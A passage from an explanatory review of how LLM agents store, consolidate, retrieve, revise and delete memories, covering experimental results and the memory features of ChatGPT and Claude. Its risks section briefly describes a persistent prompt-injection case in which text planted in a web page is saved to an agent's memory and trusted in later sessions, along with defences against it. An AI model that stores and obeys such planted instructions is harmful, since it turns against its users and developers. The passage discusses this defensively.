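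The agents also differed in how often they rewrote their notes. Hippocam normally condenses its older material again only when that material exceeds 16,000 tokens. The ALFWorld history that Zeng and colleagues analysed went through 23 such consolidations, whereas the desklamp notes in the other study went through 200 rewrites and the puzzle notes through 400 updates. Some of Zhang and colleagues' agents were still improving after 23 updates, so Hippocam's performance might yet decline over a longer period.

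Zeng and colleagues' results also offer some independent evidence that written memory can do harm. On the science tasks, two of the other systems, mem0 and HiAgent, scored 8 to 10 points below the model without memory. When mem0 began those tasks with notes from household tasks, it scored 22.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent when it began without notes. Starting with the same kind of notes, however, raised Hippocam's score by 19.2 points.

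Zeng and colleagues ran each test only once and did not give the systems equal amounts of computation. They also did not compare Hippocam with an agent that keeps its full history in context, a comparison that weakened the case for ACE and the others. Their closest test removed the repeated condensing of older history, and accuracy at choosing tools fell from 78.7 to 65.7 per cent. But that version discarded old messages when it ran out of room, so the result shows only that condensing them is better than losing them. On ALFWorld, Hippocam's method and an ordinary flat summary both completed every task. An agent whose older history was replaced with an empty placeholder still succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

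## Designs for agents that retain experience, and what deployed systems show

Hippocam did better on changing facts because it could reopen old messages after summarising them. Anyone who builds an agent with a memory has to decide what to record, when to consolidate it, whether to keep the original record afterwards, whether to store the result as text or in weights, how to find it again, and how to correct or delete it. There is experimental evidence on some of these decisions, but only proposals and company practice on others.

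### What to record and how long to keep it

An agent can record everything or use a filter to select what seems worth keeping. Text takes up little storage, but recording everything makes useful entries harder to find among greetings and repeated confirmations. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* recommends setting the filter's strictness by how much harm losing a detail would do. A medical agent should therefore filter less strictly than a casual chat assistant, because it must not lose a record of a drug allergy.

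No later rewriting can restore what the filter left out, by the data processing inequality. Context is also hard to add afterwards, so the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) advises storing each entry with its source, the period for which it holds and, where possible, a level of confidence. Without these, an agent may mistake a temporary state for a permanent one, or its own guess for something a user said.

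Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, records users' corrections, preferences and deadlines but skips anything it can work out from the code, such as where files are. This is sensible because the agent can easily look at the code again, and a stored description would become wrong as soon as someone changed the code it described.

Once the agent has written a lesson from an episode, its developers can delete the episode or keep both. Episodes take up space, and two that look alike may require different decisions, which makes it harder to retrieve the right one. But in the puzzle experiments with GPT-5.4, past episodes helped more than rewritten lessons did, which supports keeping them.

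Episodes are especially valuable for rare events, which summaries tend to drop. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 messages a day and condenses its history at least three times in a week. An instruction given on the first day never to call the production database directly might survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The desklamp notes lost their conditions in much the same way.

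### When to consolidate

Many agents consolidate after every task or on a fixed schedule. An agent that consolidates too early may draw a rule from too few cases, while waiting too long leaves related experiences unconnected. In the puzzle experiments, consolidating 32 puzzles at a time worked better than consolidating after each one.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes two systems that wait for a signal instead. LycheeMemory V2 consolidates when a segment of conversation on one subject ends, and RecMem does so when related observations recur. Waiting for recurrence would suit the customer-service agent's replacement rule, which rests on many similar requests, but not the instruction about the production database, which someone gave only once. Developers fixed both signals in advance, so neither system adjusts its timing if it turns out to be bad.

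*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* also proposes dual-buffer consolidation. New memories stay in a temporary buffer for a probation period before they can enter long-term storage. The agent then rechecks each one, removes duplicates, scores importance, and promotes only the memories that pass. For example, if an agent notes on Tuesday that a supplier's website doesn't work, but finds on Thursday that it does, it doesn't promote the note.

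The survey compares this to the transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. The comparison leaves out the most useful part, which is checking whether a memory is true. Replay does not do this, but visiting the supplier's website again does, because it provides evidence that is not in the log.

Dual-buffer consolidation is only a proposal, and the survey reports no test of it. Its designers would still have to choose the length of the probation period, the standard for promotion and what happens when the buffer fills. They would also need a way to recognise important entries before anyone needs them.

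### Text or weights

Knowledge stored in a model's weights takes up no room in the context and requires no search. But storing it there requires training, which can damage other abilities, and the result may be unreliable. The model that learned twenty invented facts one after another answered questions much better when it had the relevant fact in its context.

Text is also easier to correct than a model's weights, because nobody knows which of the billions of weights hold a given fact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes weights as attractive for knowledge that is stable, well tested and often used, but an office agent's facts about rooms and opening times meet none of these conditions.

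Some systems save the model's internal state after it has read a text, because reloading that state is faster than processing the text again. However, people can't inspect the saved state, and only the same model can use it. Spens and Burgess's gist vectors had the same weakness.

### How to retrieve

The simplest method is to load all the notes at the start of every session, which works until they no longer fit. Claude Code instead loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and opens separate topic files when it needs them.

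Larger stores have to be searched, usually for entries similar in meaning to the question. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out that this can miss the entry needed. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. The survey suggests recording with each entry the event that led to it, so that a search can follow causes as well as similarities. Researchers have hardly explored this approach. Retrieval can also add 200 to 500 milliseconds to a response, so some systems first check whether a question needs it.

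*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four conditions for a stored entry to help an agent: the entry must still exist, the search must find it, the agent must use it, and using it must improve the outcome. Suppose that the search succeeds half the time and each of the other steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, given that the step before it succeeded. Memory then helps in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36 per cent of cases. Perfect storage would raise this only to about 41 per cent, whereas a search that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would raise it to about 66 per cent. Storing more entries can even reduce how often memory helps, because more entries then compete in the search.

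### How to revise and delete

When a new message contradicts an old note, the old note may have been wrong, the world may have changed, or the two may concern different situations. For example, an agent may have noted from Tuesday's message that the north wing is closed. If that message was mistaken, the agent should correct the note. If the wing has since reopened, the note was true at the time, and the agent should record when it stopped being true. If the new message is about another building, both are right and the agent should keep both.

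Replacing old entries with the newest version is simple, but it erases the history and treats every disagreement as a change in the facts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends keeping both entries, with their sources, when the evidence does not settle which is correct. The survey also warns that correcting an entry does not correct the summaries and procedures an agent has derived from it.

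Developers can delete an entry that is no longer useful, let it expire after a set time, or rank it lower in searches. Only ranking it lower is easy to reverse, but that leaves the data stored. Removing someone's personal data requires deleting every copy, including those in the search index and backups.

Design makes a large difference to how well agents handle change, as the gap between Hippocam and ACE on changed facts showed.

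### Multimodal Filesystem Memory

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MFM, a system that combines several of these choices. MFM saves every episode as a set of files containing images, actions and outcomes. An index lists when and where each episode took place, with a short description. The agent keeps its own notes in other files, which hold local facts, general guidance, reusable procedures and the current plan.

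Consolidation can rewrite the notes but never the episodes or the index, and the notes cite the episodes that support them. When the agent doubts a note, it searches the index by time, place or action and opens the original image. In the game Minecraft, one agent had noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to return for food. It enlarged the image, saw that the animal was a wolf, and corrected both the note and the plan, which it could not have done from a written description alone.

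Su and colleagues tested MFM in Minecraft and in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. The Minecraft tasks were to mine a diamond starting from nothing, and to work towards defeating the Ender Dragon, which took up to 36,000 steps. The table shows results averaged over three runs with GPT-6-Astra. PRO-LONG keeps a searchable text log, and VISTA keeps images that the agent can reopen by number.

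| Memory | Diamond milestones (of 10) | Dragon milestones (of 24) | KiCad score (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.267 |
| PRO-LONG | 9.3 | 11.0 | 0.375 |
| VISTA | 9.7 | 12.7 | 0.400 |
| MFM | 10.0 | 16.0 | 0.440 |
| MFM without stored images | 8.7 | 9.7 | – |
| MFM without the index | 9.3 | 9.3 | – |
| MFM without consolidation | 9.0 | 9.0 | – |

With two other models, MFM's lead over VISTA on the dragon task was smaller, at less than two milestones. In KiCad, MFM still scored 0.413 when it started each task with an empty memory. Most of its advantage over an agent without memory therefore came from keeping track of the current task, and experience of earlier tasks added only 0.027.

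Without consolidation, the agent reached only 9 dragon milestones, although it still had every episode. Agents in the puzzle experiments did at least as well without consolidating, but puzzle episodes are short enough for many to fit into the context at once, and 36,000 steps of Minecraft would not fit. Consolidation in MFM also updates the current plan, so losing those updates may account for part of the drop. Removing the stored images hurt performance nearly as much, so on this task the agent needed both its notes and the evidence behind them.

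The agents also wrote reusable procedures. With procedures from an earlier task, they needed 30 per cent fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26 per cent fewer to cook meat and 7 per cent fewer to climb out of a hole. One agent traced its death in lava to a fault in an inherited procedure and stopped using that procedure.

In another experiment, new agents had to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents given only the part written before the earlier agent discovered the ore they needed did no better than agents with no memory, so the benefit came from new evidence that the earlier agent had collected by exploring.

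### ChatGPT and Claude

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 wrote memory notes only during a conversation, usually when a user asked it to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and compiles an account of the user. A version introduced in 2026 can work without the older notes.

Dreaming also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later changes to say that the user went there. The revision stops ChatGPT from suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home. But the end of July doesn't confirm that the trip happened. If the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the new note is false and sounds more certain than the old one.

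Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists OpenAI's scores for the 2025 and 2026 systems. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These gains are substantial, but they come from comparing one memory system with another, so they do not show whether dreaming works better than searching the original chats.

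Anthropic has largely dropped background summaries from its chat assistant, Claude. The earlier version, which some business customers still have, summarises a user's conversations every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would instead write short notes by topic during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation without waiting for a daily summary. However, the new version no longer reviews many conversations together each day, which might have revealed patterns that no single conversation contained.

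Anthropic offers background consolidation, as a research preview, to developers who build their own agents. *Dreams* describes a job that reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The job takes from a few minutes to tens of minutes, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text.

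The job creates a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one. This is a good safeguard against a single bad rewrite, but developers who feed each new store into the next job are still rewriting their notes repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also let the process update the memory without their review.

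The same announcement reports that Harvey, which uses these agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or a comparison with agents that only reread their transcripts, so it is unclear how much consolidation contributed.

Claude Code checks the length of the index after each change and, if the file is near its limit, reminds Claude to consolidate it by merging or removing old entries. Anthropic's documentation describes no scheduled consolidation between sessions. The software deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the conversation that would explain it. Each note records when Claude last wrote to it, but not when anyone last checked it.

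None of these documents gives the share of stored memories that are false or out of date, or the number that users correct. OpenAI's scores come from its own tests, and Anthropic's figures come from customers. An outside audit would have to compare people's stored memories with the conversations behind them. That would be difficult for ChatGPT, because the summary users can read may omit things that ChatGPT remembers, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The sources listed under a response may also be incomplete.

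### Risks that grow with a lasting memory

An agent's memory can keep it from finding the evidence that would correct a mistake. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting, so it avoids the setting and never finds out that it works. The survey suggests requiring the agent to cite specific failures for every conclusion, which would let a person check it. This helps less if the failures are unrepresentative, for example because they all happened during one outage. Giving the conclusion an expiry date would make the agent try the setting again.

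Someone may also plant an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads. Without a lasting memory, the effect would normally end with the session. According to the website i-SCOOP, an agent with write access to its memory may store the planted text, and later sessions could treat it as a trusted note. Developers can reduce the risk by giving read-only access to sessions that handle text from strangers. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from, and says developers can restore an earlier version. They would still have to find any other notes the agent had based on the planted text.

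Behaviour can change gradually even if no single entry is harmful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites research in which adding and removing entries lowered performance on earlier tasks, although the model itself had not changed. To detect this, it proposes testing the agent against a copy without the relevant experience, immediately after learning and again later. If $\Delta_0$ is the initial advantage from memory and $\Delta$ is the advantage after a delay and further updates, the share that remains is

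$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}.$$

Suppose an agent initially solves 80 per cent of a set of tasks with its memory and 60 per cent without it. After a hundred more updates, it solves 70 per cent with memory and still 60 per cent without. Memory's advantage has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10. A developer who looked only at the later comparison would see that memory still helps and might miss the decline.

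Personal data can remain in an agent's notes after a user deletes the conversation it came from. OpenAI states that deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory that ChatGPT created from it. To remove something completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude's notes remain when the user deletes the conversation. In the earlier version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary.

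Claude lets users read and delete each note. By default, it does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never stores government identity numbers. These limits reduce the amount of personal data that may later need to be deleted. Storing raw episodes increases that amount, since they contain more personal data than summaries do. Links between notes and episodes make deletion easier, because the software can follow them from a deleted conversation to every note that depends on it.

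### An office assistant after the north wing reopens

Suppose the office agent learned on Monday 2 March that Ana's office is in the north wing, and on Tuesday 3 March that the wing is closed on Fridays. On 23 March, the facilities manager writes that the wing will be open on Fridays again from the 27th. A well-designed store might then look like this.

| Entry | Content | Source | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
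| 1 | Ana's office is in the north wing | Message, 2 March | From 2 March |
| 2 | The north wing is closed on Fridays | Message, 3 March | 3 to 26 March |
| 3 | The north wing is open on Fridays | Facilities manager, 23 March | From 27 March |
| 4 | Nobody can visit Ana in her office on Fridays | Agent's inference from 1 and 2 | While 1 and 2 both hold |

The agent accepts entry 3 at once because the facilities manager is responsible for the building. If a visitor had sent the message, the agent would have kept it on probation and asked the manager. The agent gives entry 2 an end date instead of deleting it, because someone may want to know why the agent turned a visitor away on 20 March. The software then uses the link from entry 2 to entry 4 to detect that the conclusion has lost its support.

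The agent should not replace entry 4 with a note that Ana is available on Fridays. The wing is open, but the log has no record of whether she works that day. When a visitor asks, the agent can say that the wing is open and offer to check with Ana.

It might have been better not to store entry 4. Once the agent has entries 1 and 2 in its context, it can draw the conclusion in a single step, so storing the result saves almost no work. Finding both entries is harder, because a search for Ana may miss entry 2, which doesn't mention her. Overnight consolidation could solve this by linking entry 1 to everything about the north wing. The link would remain correct after the wing reopens.

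If the log grows too long to read at once, the agent can write a short overview every week. It should work from the log rather than last week's overview, so that errors do not build up. The developers can then use past questions with known answers to compare the new overview with the old one and with an agent that searches only the log. They should keep the new overview only if it does at least as well as both. None of these facts belongs in the model's weights, because the closure lasted less than four weeks and Ana could move at any time.

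If Ana asks the company to remove her details, the software can follow the links from entry 1 to entry 4 and the overview, delete her details from all three, and then remove them from the search index and the backups. If the same details were stored in the model's weights, the developers would have no dependable way to remove them.

The design still fails if the wing reopens and nobody tells the agent. Rereading the log every night would not reveal the change, because the log records only the closure. When the agent stores entry 2, it should set a review date, perhaps two weeks ahead, and on that date ask the facilities manager whether the wing is still closed.
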